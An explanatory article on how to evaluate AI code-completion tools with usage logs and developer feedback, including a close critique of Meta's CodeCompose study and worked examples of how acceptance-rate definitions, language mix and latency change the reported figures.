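# Evaluating AI code-completion tools in production with usage data and developer feedback

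## Code completion tools and the two kinds of evidence about them

A code completion tool is software in a programmer's editor that suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types. The suggestion may be the rest of a word, a whole line or a block of several lines, and the programmer accepts it with a single key press. Editors have long had a simple version that lists the operations an object allows, traditionally in alphabetical order, when the programmer types a dot after the object's name. The current kind, which began to spread with the first release of GitHub Copilot in 2021, uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next.

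Code completion tools cost money, and developers spend part of each day reading their suggestions, so someone eventually has to judge whether a tool is worth having. There are two kinds of evidence. Telemetry is the automatic record of editor events, such as a suggestion appearing or a developer accepting it. Developer feedback is what people report in surveys, interviews and comments.

### From keystroke to accepted suggestion

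Most current tools display a suggestion as grey text after the cursor. When the developer types or pauses, the tool first checks whether the cursor is in a sensible place for a suggestion; Copilot, for instance, rules out the middle of a word. The tool then collects context, mainly the code around the cursor, and passes it to the model, which may run on a remote server or on the developer's own machine. JetBrains, a maker of code editors, ran the model locally in *Full Line Code Completion* (2024), so it had to fit into a limited share of the editor's memory and still be fast enough to feel seamless.

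If the developer types something else before the model returns its continuation, the tool drops the request. Otherwise, filters remove suggestions that would not compile or that look unwanted. If a suggestion remains, the tool shows it as grey text. The developer then presses Tab to accept it, presses Escape or moves the cursor to cancel it, or keeps typing.

Developers accept only a small share of the suggestions that completion models generate. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 31% of the suggestions generated by JetBrains' models were shown to developers, who accepted 31% of those, or roughly one in ten of all generated suggestions. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) described similar losses at Google and listed their causes: the model lacks confidence, it answers too late, the prediction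 is poor, or the user does not notice it. A team that counts only acceptances cannot tell these causes apart. A slow connection and a weak model both reduce accepted suggestions, but they need different fixes.

### How completion differs from chat and from agents

Inline completion needs no request, whereas in a chat the developer writes one in ordinary language and reads a reply, often over several rounds. According to *Programming by Chat* (2026), early completion tools reacted to the code at the cursor, worked within a single file or similarly small context, and could not run code or coordinate edits across files.

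A coding agent can edit files and run commands itself on a developer's instruction. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) written by five such agents. In one of their examples, the agent receives a problem description, writes a change, submits it with an explanation, and revises it after a human reviewer comments.

A developer using code completion makes many small decisions a day, each with a clear time when the suggestion appeared and another when the developer accepted or rejected it. An agent delivers one large change that a colleague reviews as a whole, so dividing accepted suggestions by suggestions shown has no obvious meaning for agents. The name Copilot now covers completion, chat and agents, so a survey question about "using Copilot" mixes three activities. *Survey Questions*, from the software delivery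 research programme DORA, avoids this by asking separately how often people use AI in each mode, and a team writing its own survey would benefit from doing the same.

### How widely developers still use completion in 2026

It is hard to establish how many developers use code completion because the large surveys now concentrate on agents. JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Use of Copilot, the product most closely associated with completion, fell from 29% of developers to 21% in a year. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put agent use at 59%, up from 31% the year before. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and the gap between 59% and 90% suggests that such figures are imprecise.

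Direct evidence on completion comes from vendors, and it conflicts. In *The third era of AI software development*, written early in 2026, Michael Truell of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, says that most of its users never touch the Tab key. He reports that Cursor had about 2.5 completion users for every agent user in March 2025, but two agent users for every completion user when he wrote. But GitHub's *The road to better completions* calls completion the most widely used Copilot feature. That post compares GitHub's model with GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that it dates from 2025, before most of the shift Truell describes. People who choose Cursor are also probably keener on agents than the average Copilot subscriber.

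In a second post from the same survey, JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their code in full, that they wrote 38% themselves with some AI assistance, and that they wrote 27% with none. (The averages exceed 100% because respondents picked ranges.) "Some AI assistance" includes chat as well as completion, so the 38% doesn't measure completion alone. But only about 22% of developers relied on agents for more than four fifths of their code. Most still type a good part of their code themselves, and a completion tool can help with that. A drop in the number of accepted suggestions during 2026 may therefore mean only that developers have moved some of their work to agents, not that the suggestions have become worse.

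### Why offline tests do not settle the matter

The easiest way to evaluate a model is to hide a piece of finished code and have the model restore it. Researchers call this offline evaluation, because no developer is involved. In online evaluation, they observe people using the tool in their own work.

An older example shows how much a model's accuracy in offline tests can differ from its accuracy in use. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built for IntelliCode, Microsoft's completion feature at the time. The model ranked the possible operations after a dot by likelihood. It was tested offline on code from 2,700 popular Python projects, using the 80 tokens (word-sized pieces of code) before each hidden operation. Recall@5, the proportion of cases in which the right answer was among the top five suggestions, was 90.23%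 in the offline test and about 70% when Microsoft released the model to users of its editors.

Svyatkovskiy and colleagues offered two explanations. The open-source code they had trained on differed from the code people write at work, and finished code differs from code in the middle of an edit. Privacy rules prevented them from looking at the users' code, so both remain conjectures. The second difference seems to me too general for any better model to remove, because a test that hides one line leaves the surrounding code in its final state, and developers rarely work with surrounding code that is already finished.

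That difference comes from the test, so a better model would not remove it. Offline tests are still good for choosing between models. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues cite work at Facebook in which models that did better offline also did better in use, and they saw the same among about 2,000 of their own users.

For longer suggestions, matching the hidden original proves little, because ten lines of code have many acceptable versions, while a single operation usually has one right answer. GitHub therefore inserts Copilot's suggestions into projects that have good automated tests and checks whether the code still builds and passes. Developers don't always want code that passes, so a separate language model also scores the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub's own developers then try the model. Finally, an A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results.

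Replaying old records also can't reproduce how people change their behaviour when the tool changes. JetBrains added a component that blocks requests unlikely to lead to an accepted suggestion, with a threshold that should have blocked around 20% of them. In an A/B test with about 3,500 users, suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the shortfall to users interacting differently with the tool, which created new opportunities for suggestions.

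Correctness is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's study of its own users, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, cites a survey in which developers tolerated wrong suggestions and sometimes valued them. Even a correct suggestion takes time to read and may interrupt a developer's train of thought.

### What telemetry and feedback can each answer

A team can use telemetry to find out whether developers accepted a larger fraction of Python suggestions after an update. But telemetry doesn't show why a developer pressed Escape, because the record looks the same whether the suggestion was wrong or was right but badly timed.

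Developer feedback is the way to find out whether suggestions break people's concentration. Developers don't keep track of how much accepted code is still in the file ten minutes later, so feedback is a poor way to measure that. Copilot's software checks it automatically.

Interpreting either kind of evidence requires some idea of what "helping" means. The SPACE framework divides developer productivity into five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance (outcomes such as reliability), activity (counts of work done), communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow (the ability to make progress without interruption). GitHub's survey covered every dimension except activity, which researchers generally prefer to measure directly.

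### Combining the two

Mixed methods research collects both numerical and verbal evidence and draws conclusions from the two together. Storey, Hoda and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Principles for Mixed Methods Research in Software Engineering*, emphasize that the combination should yield something that neither kind of evidence would alone. A usage chart followed by a page of quotations does not meet that standard. Strictly, a survey of agree-or-disagree scores matched to usage records does not meet it either, since both are numerical. *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* sets out three basic designs, which differ mainly in the order in which researchers collect the two kinds of evidence.

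In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of evidence in the same phase and compare them. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days, using questionnaires and recordings of screen, mouse and keyboard. Inline suggestions and chat each made tasks more efficient and lowered developers' perceived workload, but using both within one task reduced the benefit. Meta likewise combined usage records with developers' comments when it evaluated CodeCompose, its in-house completion tool.

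An explanatory sequential design starts with numbers and then uses interviews to explain them. GitHub went through an informal version of this. It first tuned Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then heard from developers that the result did not reflect their needs. A high rate can come from many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to optimise for the amount of accepted text that developers keep. A team could do this more deliberately: use telemetry to pick five people who accept many suggestions and five who accept few, then ask each of them about recent examples.

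The exploratory sequential design reverses the order, starting with interviews and then collecting quantitative data to test what they suggest. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* gives a medical case in which researchers interviewed 27 hospital pharmacists and turned the themes into questions for a survey of 274. JetBrains' work on filtering is a close equivalent for completion tools, although it relied on other people's research, in which users had reported that suggestions distracted them. The company built a filter to hide unpromising suggestions and ran an A/B test, counting how often people explicitly cancelled a suggestion. The cancellation rate fell by 36.7% among Java users. It also fell among Python and Kotlin users, but those groups were small and the differences could be due to chance.

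Mixed methods also allow triangulation, which means checking one conclusion against evidence gathered in different ways. Storey and colleagues trace the term to the 1960s and note that the sociologist Norman Denzin later distinguished triangulation within one method from triangulation between methods, which he considered the stronger protection against bias. For example, if a code completion tool records some acceptances twice, the acceptance rate and the count of accepted characters will both rise, so their agreement does not confirm either measure. Interviews are not affected by that error, but both interviews and surveys reach only people who are willing to answer, and may miss developers who switched the tool off in the first week.

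## How Meta evaluated CodeCompose

*CodeCompose* (Murali, Bolin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built a completion tool for its own engineers, released it in stages, and then examined usage records and the engineers' comments. The paper gives enough detail for an outsider to check its conclusions. A team evaluating code completion today would collect much the same evidence, although the tool itself is dated. Its model had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by current standards, and Mann, in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that Meta has since asked thousands of engineers to use an in-house coding agent, MetaCode.

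### Rollout and logging

Meta first gave CodeCompose to a few hundred early adopters who were excited by the technology and would report problems quickly. People who choose to use a tool may also accept more of its suggestions than most developers would, a bias called self-selection. The team therefore added developers at random and discarded all usage data from before that stage.

Meta released CodeCompose for one group of languages at a time, starting with Python, then Hack (a language specific to Meta), Flow (a form of JavaScript) and C++ together, then the rest. Within each group, the team added 25% of developers at a time, and between increases it collected complaints and fixed what it could.

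Developers did not have to ask for CodeCompose. One randomly selected engineer had never heard of it until it began completing a small script. The number of people who saw suggestions therefore measures how widely Meta rolled out the tool and is weak evidence of demand.

The published usage figures cover 15 to 30 April 2023. By then, CodeCompose had been available for at least two weeks in each of nine languages, and the team had fixed faults in the logging. The software recorded when a suggestion appeared, whether the developer accepted or rejected it, and the length of each accepted suggestion. It also counted the characters developers typed, excluding large pastes and automated refactoring. A single program between the editors and the model did nearly all of this recording, so suggestions in notebooks counted the same way as those in ordinary editors.

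### The usage figures

CodeCompose made 4.5 million suggestions in that period, and about 16,000 developers saw at least one. They accepted 22% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. Accepted suggestions made up 8% of the code they wrote.

These totals come to an average of about 280 suggestions and roughly 60 acceptances per developer, or about six acceptances a day over the period's ten working days. People who wrote code all day must have accepted more, since the 16,000 include anyone who saw at least one suggestion.

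| Language | Suggestions shown | Developers | Acceptance rate | Share of typed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1.87 million | 10,700 | 22% | 8% |
| Hack | 1.25 million | 5,500 | 22.5% | 10% |
| C++ | 608,100 | 2,500 | 20% | 10% |
| Flow (JavaScript) | 583,200 | 2,500 | 18.2% | 7% |
| Rust | 74,200 | 212 | 17.2% | 9% |
| Objective-C++ | 56,500 | 429 | 18% | 6% |
| Objective-C | 34,400 | 299 | 18.1% | 6% |
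| C | 23,500 | 201 | 21.3% | 12% |
| TypeScript | 8,900 | 76 | 19% | 10% |
| All | 4.5 million | 16,000 | 22% | 8% |

(The developers in the separate rows add up to more than 16,000 because some people write in several languages.)

Python and Hack accounted for about 70% of the suggestions, so the overall acceptance rate mostly reflects those two languages. Murali and colleagues note that Python had many users because CodeCompose was rolled out for it first. They also warn that in a language with few users, such as TypeScript, a handful of people could have skewed the figures.

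The languages rank differently by acceptance rate and by share of typed code. Rust had the lowest acceptance rate of the nine, yet its share of typed code was above the average. The 212 Rust developers saw about 350 suggestions each, twice as many as Python developers did, so even a low acceptance rate can produce a lot of code. The accepted suggestions may also have been longer. A team that looked only at acceptance rates might have concluded that the tool was failing for Rust.

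The study gives another example of offline results differing from real use. In the offline test, on files from Meta's own codebase, the model exactly reproduced the hidden end of a line in 57.7% of cases for Hack, 52.2% for Flow, 48.8% for Python and 40% for C++. Hack also had the highest acceptance rate when developers used the tool, but Flow, second in the offline test, had the lowest of the four, behind C++. Murali and colleagues do not discuss this reversal, and the usage records do not explain it.

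### How the authors labelled the comments

The team gathered written feedback from a discussion group on Meta's internal network, where CodeCompose users could post whatever they liked. Posts showed the writer's name, and everyone in the company could read and reply to them. The group received 70 responses over 15 days.

The team sorted the comments by thematic coding, which means giving each comment a short label and grouping the labels into themes. It first agreed on a set of labels, which it refined while reading the comments. Two authors then labelled the comments independently, and the team met again to settle disagreements and adjust the labels.

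| Theme | What the comment reported | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Generally favourable | The tool is great and the writer will keep using it | 18 |
| Discovery | Help in finding unfamiliar operations or writing routine code faster | 16 |
| Acceleration | Faster coding | 14 |
| Accuracy | Suggestions that were accurate and not distracting | 11 |
| Documentation | Help in writing explanations inside the code | 5 |
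| Unfavourable | The tool is not useful | 6 |

Murali and colleagues sorted developer feedback into five favourable themes and only one unfavourable theme. This is reasonable for learning what makes developers find the tool useful, which was their aim. It is less helpful for deciding what to fix, because complaints about wrong suggestions and keyboard shortcuts are both classed as "unfavourable".

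The counts add up to exactly 70, so each comment received one label even if it made several points. One developer was delighted that CodeCompose had supplied a variable whose name and location they could not remember. That comment could go under accuracy or discovery, and arguably under acceleration too. The discovery theme covers both finding an unfamiliar operation and writing routine code faster, and the latter is hard to tell apart from acceleration. A difference of 16 to 14 is therefore no reason to think developers valued discovery more than speed.

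### What the comments added to the records

The most useful comments describe specific coding experiences. The paper paraphrases them, so the wording is not always the engineers' own. One developer found that CodeCompose slowed them down because it sometimes suggested functions that didn't exist, whereas the older autocomplete had offered real ones. The developer wanted a way to switch between the two. Another reported that suggested function calls looked sensible but did not match the inputs the function required.

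When a developer rejects a suggestion because it calls a function that doesn't exist, the logs record it like any other rejection. If the developer misses the mistake and accepts the suggestion, the acceptance counts in the tool's favour. The logs don't include the time spent finding the mistake later, because Meta logged no events after the acceptance.

Developers also complained that CodeCompose competed with the older autocomplete, because both could offer suggestions at the same moment and both used the Tab key. If a developer pressed Tab to accept the older autocomplete's entry and got CodeCompose's grey text instead, the software would presumably have logged an accepted suggestion. Murali and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened, so it is hard to say whether it noticeably inflated the 22% acceptance rate.

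Some comments suggest that the usage records understate the tool's value. One engineer, returning to programming after a break, was working with a library in which a single operation can take hundreds of settings. CodeCompose supplied the right one several times a day, saving the engineer minutes of searching each time. Such a setting may be only a few characters long, so it adds almost nothing to the share of code that came from CodeCompose.

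Documentation poses the opposite problem. One developer said that without CodeCompose they would never have written so many lines of explanation for their code. Those lines count towards the 8%, but they saved no typing because the developer would not otherwise have written them. The extra documentation may well be worth having, but a reader who takes the 8% as typing saved will overestimate the saving by the amount of such text.

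The paper also infers from the comments that developers gained most if they wrote routine code, followed Meta's usual patterns and used standard libraries. Those who worked with specialised libraries or in unusual styles gained less. The usage table cannot show this because it groups developers by language, not by the kind of work they do.

### What Meta changed in response

Feedback most clearly affected the length of suggestions. When the tool suggested a large block, it pushed the developer's existing code down the screen, then moved it back up if the developer typed something else. Developers also had to keep switching between writing their own code and reviewing the tool's. After several attempts, the team settled on completing only the current line, and on suggesting nothing if there was any code other than closing brackets or similar characters to the right of the cursor. Developers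 who wanted more could press Tab repeatedly, correcting each line before moving to the next. They could also request a longer block with a keyboard shortcut, though few did.

Developers also told the team they would accept a wait of 300 to 500 milliseconds, but not more than a second. Meta responded by caching recent answers and waiting for a 20-millisecond pause in typing before sending a request. It also decided against a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model, which was slightly more accurate on single lines but too slow.

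The team also learned from early users' comments that suggestions improved when the model could take account of the code after the cursor and which file the developer was editing, so they changed the training to include this information. In the offline test, exact matches rose from 35.5% under the earlier training method to 48.8% for Python, and from 37.8% to 57.7% for Hack.

Murali and colleagues collected these lessons from hundreds of early adopters and published the themes without counts. The 70 labelled comments behind the study's headline satisfaction figure seem to have had less influence. The researchers say only that they are exploring solutions to invented functions and the clash with the older autocomplete, and that such problems deserve more design research. Meta appears to have benefited more from asking a few hundred early users what annoyed them, while the product could still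 change, than from calculating a percentage afterwards, which may help a team with limited time decide where to spend it.

Meta later reversed its decision to show one line at a time. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the company brought back longer suggestions, with rules to stop them from disrupting the code a developer was working on.

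### Testing the 91.5% figure

Murali and colleagues report that 91.5% of CodeCompose's users responded favourably, but this figure is the share of comments that were favourable (64 of 70, or 91.4%). Even if every comment came from a different person, the commenters made up less than 0.5% of the 16,000 developers who had seen a suggestion.

The 64 favourable answers out of 70 came from volunteers, whose views may differ from those of people who didn't volunteer. A random sample of that size would be informative, putting the true figure somewhere between about 83% and 96%, but that margin of error doesn't account for who volunteers.

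Even if only half of the 16,000 developers liked CodeCompose, the forum would still have produced its 64 favourable and 6 unfavourable comments if 0.8% of the satisfied developers and just under 0.1% of the dissatisfied ones had posted. Neither rate is implausible for a company forum where everyone can see who wrote what. The bias could also run in the other direction, since annoyed people are often quick to complain, and the true share of satisfied developers might then be higher than 91.5%. The comments alone don't show which way the bias runs. DX's *AI-assisted code authoring at scale*, a newsletter from a company that sells tools for measuring developer productivity, was also sceptical about relying on an open feedback channel alone.

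Because the posts included their writers' names, Meta could have compared how often these people accepted suggestions with how often everyone else did. The study reports no such comparison. If the people who posted had accepted 40% of suggestions, for example, while the average was 22%, that would have shown that the forum attracted enthusiasts.

Eighteen of the favourable comments say little beyond approval. The other 46, about two thirds of the 70 comments, name a particular benefit. Approval without detail is evidence that someone was pleased, but it doesn't help explain why.

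Members of the team that built CodeCompose labelled the comments, and they had an interest in the result. This probably had little effect on the headline figure, because it is usually easy to tell whether a comment is favourable. It is a greater concern for the themes, which have loose boundaries. Murali and colleagues respond that two people labelled the comments independently before comparing their results, and they accept that other people might have sorted the comments differently. Independent labelling guards against one person's quirks but less well against hopes that both people share, and Murali and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed at first.

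They also considered response bias, the tendency to give the answer one thinks the questioner wants. They argue against it on the grounds that Meta has an open culture and that the engineers who posted are far from the tool's developers in the organisation. They cite *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012), which measured the effect in Bangalore. An interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones to 200 men and told them that one phone used her new video player. Among those who expressed a preference, 103 chose her phone and 41 chose the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

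The ratio was 5 to 1 when a foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator, but only 1.7 to 1 when a local graduate student questioned other students, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second case is the closest match to engineers commenting on a colleague's work, so it gives Meta's argument some support. But students were also influenced in a further experiment, in which Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse. Only 1 student in 50 preferred the worse clip when the interviewer claimed neither, compared with 10 in 50 when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. Since nobody at Meta was interviewing anyone, politeness is probably a smaller problem there than the question of who chose to post. Murali and colleagues do acknowledge that developers may have been uncomfortable criticising the tool in front of colleagues.

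Their strongest reply is that fewer than 1% of developers switched CodeCompose off, although doing so was easy. They infer that most developers found it a net benefit. This evidence has an advantage over the forum because it covers every user, not only those who post. It does rule out widespread, severe dissatisfaction. If suggestions had made work unbearable for a tenth of Meta's engineers, far more than 1% would surely have switched the tool off.

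It is much weaker evidence about mild dissatisfaction. Meta had turned the tool on for people, and people tend to keep the default. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson pooled 58 studies of default options with 73,675 participants and found that making an option the default moved decisions towards it by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect. Those studies come from many fields, so the effect may be a different size for a feature in a code editor. But a developer who finds the suggestions useless can type past them, which takes less effort than finding the setting to turn them off.

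Meta's later experience supports this. Dunay and colleagues report that several users complained that longer suggestions moved their code around. Yet the share of people who had turned CodeCompose off stayed constant, below 0.8%, and fewer than 0.1% used a separate switch to turn off only the longer suggestions. So users can be annoyed enough to complain without any visible change in the opt-out rate.

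Even with a rate below 1%, nearly 160 of the 16,000 developers may have switched the tool off. That is more than twice the number of comments in the whole study and far more than the six unfavourable ones. Those who switched it off were best placed to explain what was wrong with it, and Meta could have found them in its records and asked them.

### Why the study does not show a productivity gain

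Murali and colleagues write that a high acceptance rate does not mean developers are more productive, and that productivity "has to be measured explicitly". In discussing the study's limits, they disclaim any conclusion about productivity. They are less careful elsewhere. They say the usage table demonstrates faster typing, although it contains acceptance rates and shares of code and no measurement of time. They also conclude that CodeCompose saves effort in searching for documentation, based on comments from some engineers and without any timing of the searches.

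The 8% figure measures how much of the typed code came from CodeCompose, not how much work it saved. Developers spend much of their day on things other than typing, and the figure doesn't account for the time they spend reading suggestions or any time they spend later rewriting or deleting the ones they accepted.

A reader of DX's newsletter pointed out that CodeCompose's 22% acceptance rate leaves about 3.5 million rejected suggestions, and guessed that these distracted engineers more than the accepted ones helped. Spread over 16,000 people and ten working days, that is around 22 rejections per person per day. Reading them at two seconds each would take less than a minute a day, so reading time alone doesn't support the objection. An interruption may affect concentration for longer than it lasts, but the study did not measure this. Fourteen comments reported faster coding and at least one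 reported slower coding, but there were no timings to check these reports against.

Meta's evaluation lacks a comparison between developers who had the tool and similar developers who did not. Murali and colleagues mention a Google trial that made this comparison among more than 10,000 employees. Those with code completion spent 6% less time between builds and tests than a control group. This is only an indirect measure of finished software, and gains in coding can be much larger than gains in what reaches users. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, cites a Reuters investigation into Meta's use of coding agents, in which changes to internal code rose by 220% in a year while those that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%.

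Meta rolled out CodeCompose in steps for each group of languages. At the first step, a randomly chosen quarter of developers had the tool and the other three quarters were still waiting for it. The team did this to keep enthusiasts from distorting the acceptance rate, but it could also have compared how long the two groups took between builds, or how many changes they completed. DX reports that the rollout took four weeks, so each step may have lasted only about a week. That would be long enough to detect a difference in time between builds among thousands of developers, but too short to learn whether features reached users any sooner.

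## Logging suggestions and calculating the acceptance rate

Meta's 22% acceptance rate covers only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. If Meta had counted every suggestion that appeared, the rate would probably have been lower. To compare its own rate with a published one, or with last month's, a team needs to know which events the software recorded and which of them went into the calculation.

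### The events to record

A suggestion can fail at several points before the developer can accept it. The log needs an entry for each of those points, with an identifier that links all the entries for one suggestion.

| Event | What happens | Details worth storing |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The tool detects a point where a suggestion might help | Developer (under a pseudonym), language, editor, tool version |
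| Request | The tool sends the surrounding code to the model | Time, model version |
| Response | The model returns a suggestion | Time, length, and the reason if a filter removes it |
| Display | The suggestion appears in the editor | Time, length in characters and lines |
| Acceptance | The developer accepts all or part of it | Time, characters and lines accepted |
| Dismissal | The suggestion disappears without being accepted | Time, and whether the developer cancelled it or typed on |

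*Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* lists no events between an opportunity to offer a suggestion and the display of that suggestion. From the listed events alone, an analyst can tell that a suggestion never appeared, but not whether the model was slow or a filter removed its answer.

Tools also differ in what they count as an opportunity. Copilot uses rules of thumb about where the cursor is. In *The Golden Metrics*, a post from the makers of the rival tool Codeium, Nick counts every edit, even a single typed character. Rates per opportunity are therefore comparable only within one tool.

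Nick uses three rates to describe how an opportunity becomes an accepted suggestion. The attempt rate is the fraction of opportunities at which the tool tries to make a suggestion, the feedback rate is the fraction of those attempts that produce a displayed suggestion, and the acceptance rate is the fraction of displayed suggestions that developers accept. A low attempt rate is usually a deliberate design choice. A low feedback rate may come from strict filters, but it often means the developer typed something else before the suggestion arrived.

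Losses at the second stage can be large. Dunay and colleagues looked for wasted computing time at Meta and found that 47% of the suggestions the model generated never appeared. The software also cut off 54% of all generated characters before display, mainly because they ran past the end of the block the developer was working in. Meta then let the editor cancel a request partway through, which reduced the average round-trip time to the model by 45%.

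A log kept on the model's server can omit suggestions that developers see. Meta's tool, for example, caches recent answers, so some suggestions reach the screen without a new request to the model. Murali and colleagues avoided this gap by logging between the editor and the model. They also had the editor send a notice when each suggestion arrived, so that they could measure the developer's full wait.

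### The formula and the 750-millisecond rule

The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, so it depends on what counts as shown. A suggestion may appear for a tenth of a second while someone is typing steadily, and at Meta the next keystroke removes it. The tool may then offer much the same text again after each new character. If every appearance counts as a display, the log can record a fast typist as rejecting the same idea several times without having read it.

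Google and Meta count only suggestions that stay visible for at least 750 milliseconds. Google's rate, as Chandra and Tabachnyk define it, also requires that the user is not typing during that time. Murali and colleagues explain that developers need a chance to see and understand a suggestion before their response is meaningful. This reasoning supports having some minimum, but it doesn't show that 750 milliseconds is better than 500 or 1,000. A team can log how long each suggestion was visible and apply the cut-off afterwards, which lets it check whether its conclusions depend on the number chosen.

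Suppose a tool records 1,000 opportunities and displays 600 suggestions. Of these, 200 disappear too quickly to read, and developers accept 120 of the other 400.

| What counts as the total | Calculation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All opportunities | 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12% |
| All displays | 120 ÷ 600 | 20% |
| Displays long enough to read | 120 ÷ 400 | 30% |

All three figures are correct. The 30% best reflects what developers think of suggestions they have had time to read, while the 12% better reflects how often the tool produces anything they want. If a slow server halved the number of brief displays, readable displays and acceptances, the rate in the first row would fall to 6%, but the lower two would stay at 20% and 30%.

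Some people press Tab very quickly, which further complicates the rule. Suppose 20 of the 120 acceptances came within 750 milliseconds. Dividing all 120 by the 400 longer displays still gives 30%, but it includes 20 acceptances whose displays are missing from the total. Leaving the quick acceptances out of both numbers gives 100 out of 400, or 25%. Including them in both gives 120 out of 420, or 28.6%. I would use this last rate, since someone who accepts a suggestion has presumably seen it.

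These differences are large enough to distort comparisons between companies. GitHub's study reported a rate of 27% for Copilot in early 2022, counting every completion shown. Google reported 37% in 2024 under its stricter rule. If a third of Copilot's displays had been too brief to read, as in the example, its rate under Google's rule would have been about 40%. Nobody outside GitHub can tell what the real proportion was. GitHub now gives customers a dashboard that defines the rate as the percentage of suggestions users accept, with no minimum display time, so its figures are not comparable with Google's or Meta's.

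### When every language improves and the total falls

Even when the acceptance rate is defined the same way throughout, the overall rate can move in the opposite direction from the rate for every language. In this invented example, a company's developers see 1,000 suggestions in each of two months but do more of their work in C++ in the second month.

| Language | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
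| Python | 200 of 800 (25%) | 108 of 400 (27%) |
| C++ | 20 of 200 (10%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |
| Total | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The acceptance rate rose by two percentage points in each language, but the overall rate fell by four because C++, which had the lower rate in both months, went from 20% to 60% of the suggestions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that the tool had got worse.

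Holding the mix constant corrects for this. Applying the second month's rates to the first month's mix gives 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 12% = 24%, two percentage points above the original 22%. The same calculation works for editors, teams, or new and long-standing users.

Acceptance rates differ enough between languages that a change in which languages developers use can shift a company's overall rate. Dasdan, Bakal and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, found rates between about 14% and 32% in the dozen languages that developers at Zoominfo, a business data company, used most. The rates for web page markup, style sheets, data files and database queries were lower than those for general-purpose languages. If developers spent a month redesigning the website, the company's rate could fall with no change to Copilot.

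A company must also decide whether to pool all suggestions or average the rates of individual developers. If one developer accepts 180 of 900 suggestions and another accepts 50 of 100, the pooled rate is 23%, but the average of their two rates is 35%. Pooling gives heavy users more weight instead of counting every developer equally. Dasdan and colleagues define a team's rate as the average across its developers.

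Zoominfo's overall acceptance rate was 33%, slightly higher than the rate for any of the dozen languages it reported. Pooling all suggestions would be very unlikely to produce this result, because the languages left out had very few suggestions. The likely explanation is that the 33% appears to be an average of daily rates, which gives every day equal weight, and Zoominfo's rate usually rose at weekends, when there were fewer suggestions.

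### Suggestions or lines

Over 26 days in late 2024, Zoominfo's developers accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the lines it suggested. A ten-line suggestion counts the same as a one-line suggestion in the first figure but ten times as much in the second.

Dividing 20 by 33 shows that the average accepted suggestion contributed about 60% as many lines as the average suggestion offered. Developers may have preferred shorter suggestions. They may also have accepted parts of longer ones, because Zoominfo's suggestion rate counts taking the first line of an eight-line block as a full acceptance. Logging both the length offered and the length accepted can separate the two explanations.

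The unit can also change a comparison. Zoominfo's developers accepted similar shares of suggestions in the JetBrains editors and in Visual Studio Code, but the share of lines they accepted was about 50% higher in Visual Studio Code. Copilot's suggestions were shorter on average there, which may partly explain the difference, but Dasdan and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

Length seems to have put developers off less at Meta. After the company introduced multi-line suggestions, developers accepted these and single-line suggestions at similar rates of about 29%. Multi-line suggestions made up 16% of displays but 42% of accepted characters, so each accepted one supplied nearly four times as much text as an accepted single line. The acceptance rate doesn't capture this difference. Meta offered multi-line suggestions only at selected places, such as the end of a block, where they were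 less likely to disrupt existing code.

### How speed and caution change the rate

Meta tested several changes meant to make CodeCompose faster. For each one, it gave the faster version to half the developers and compared the two halves for a week. One change, a more efficient method of running part of the model, increased the number of suggestions displayed by 13% and the acceptance rate by 8%. Another cut the typical time to generate a suggestion by 29%. It increased the number of suggestions displayed by 26% and the number accepted by 17%, so the acceptance rate fell slightly.

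Developers in the second test accepted more suggestions than before, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't suggest that the tool got worse. Dunay and colleagues suspect that the extra speed let suggestions appear at moments when developers were less likely to accept them. For instance, a developer who has just rejected a suggestion and typed one more character is unlikely to accept a new one, even if it appears immediately.

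Nick describes how Codeium tried a model 60% larger, which raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points. But the larger model was slower, and so many suggestions arrived too late that developers accepted less text per opportunity. Codeium had to make the model run faster before the change was worthwhile.

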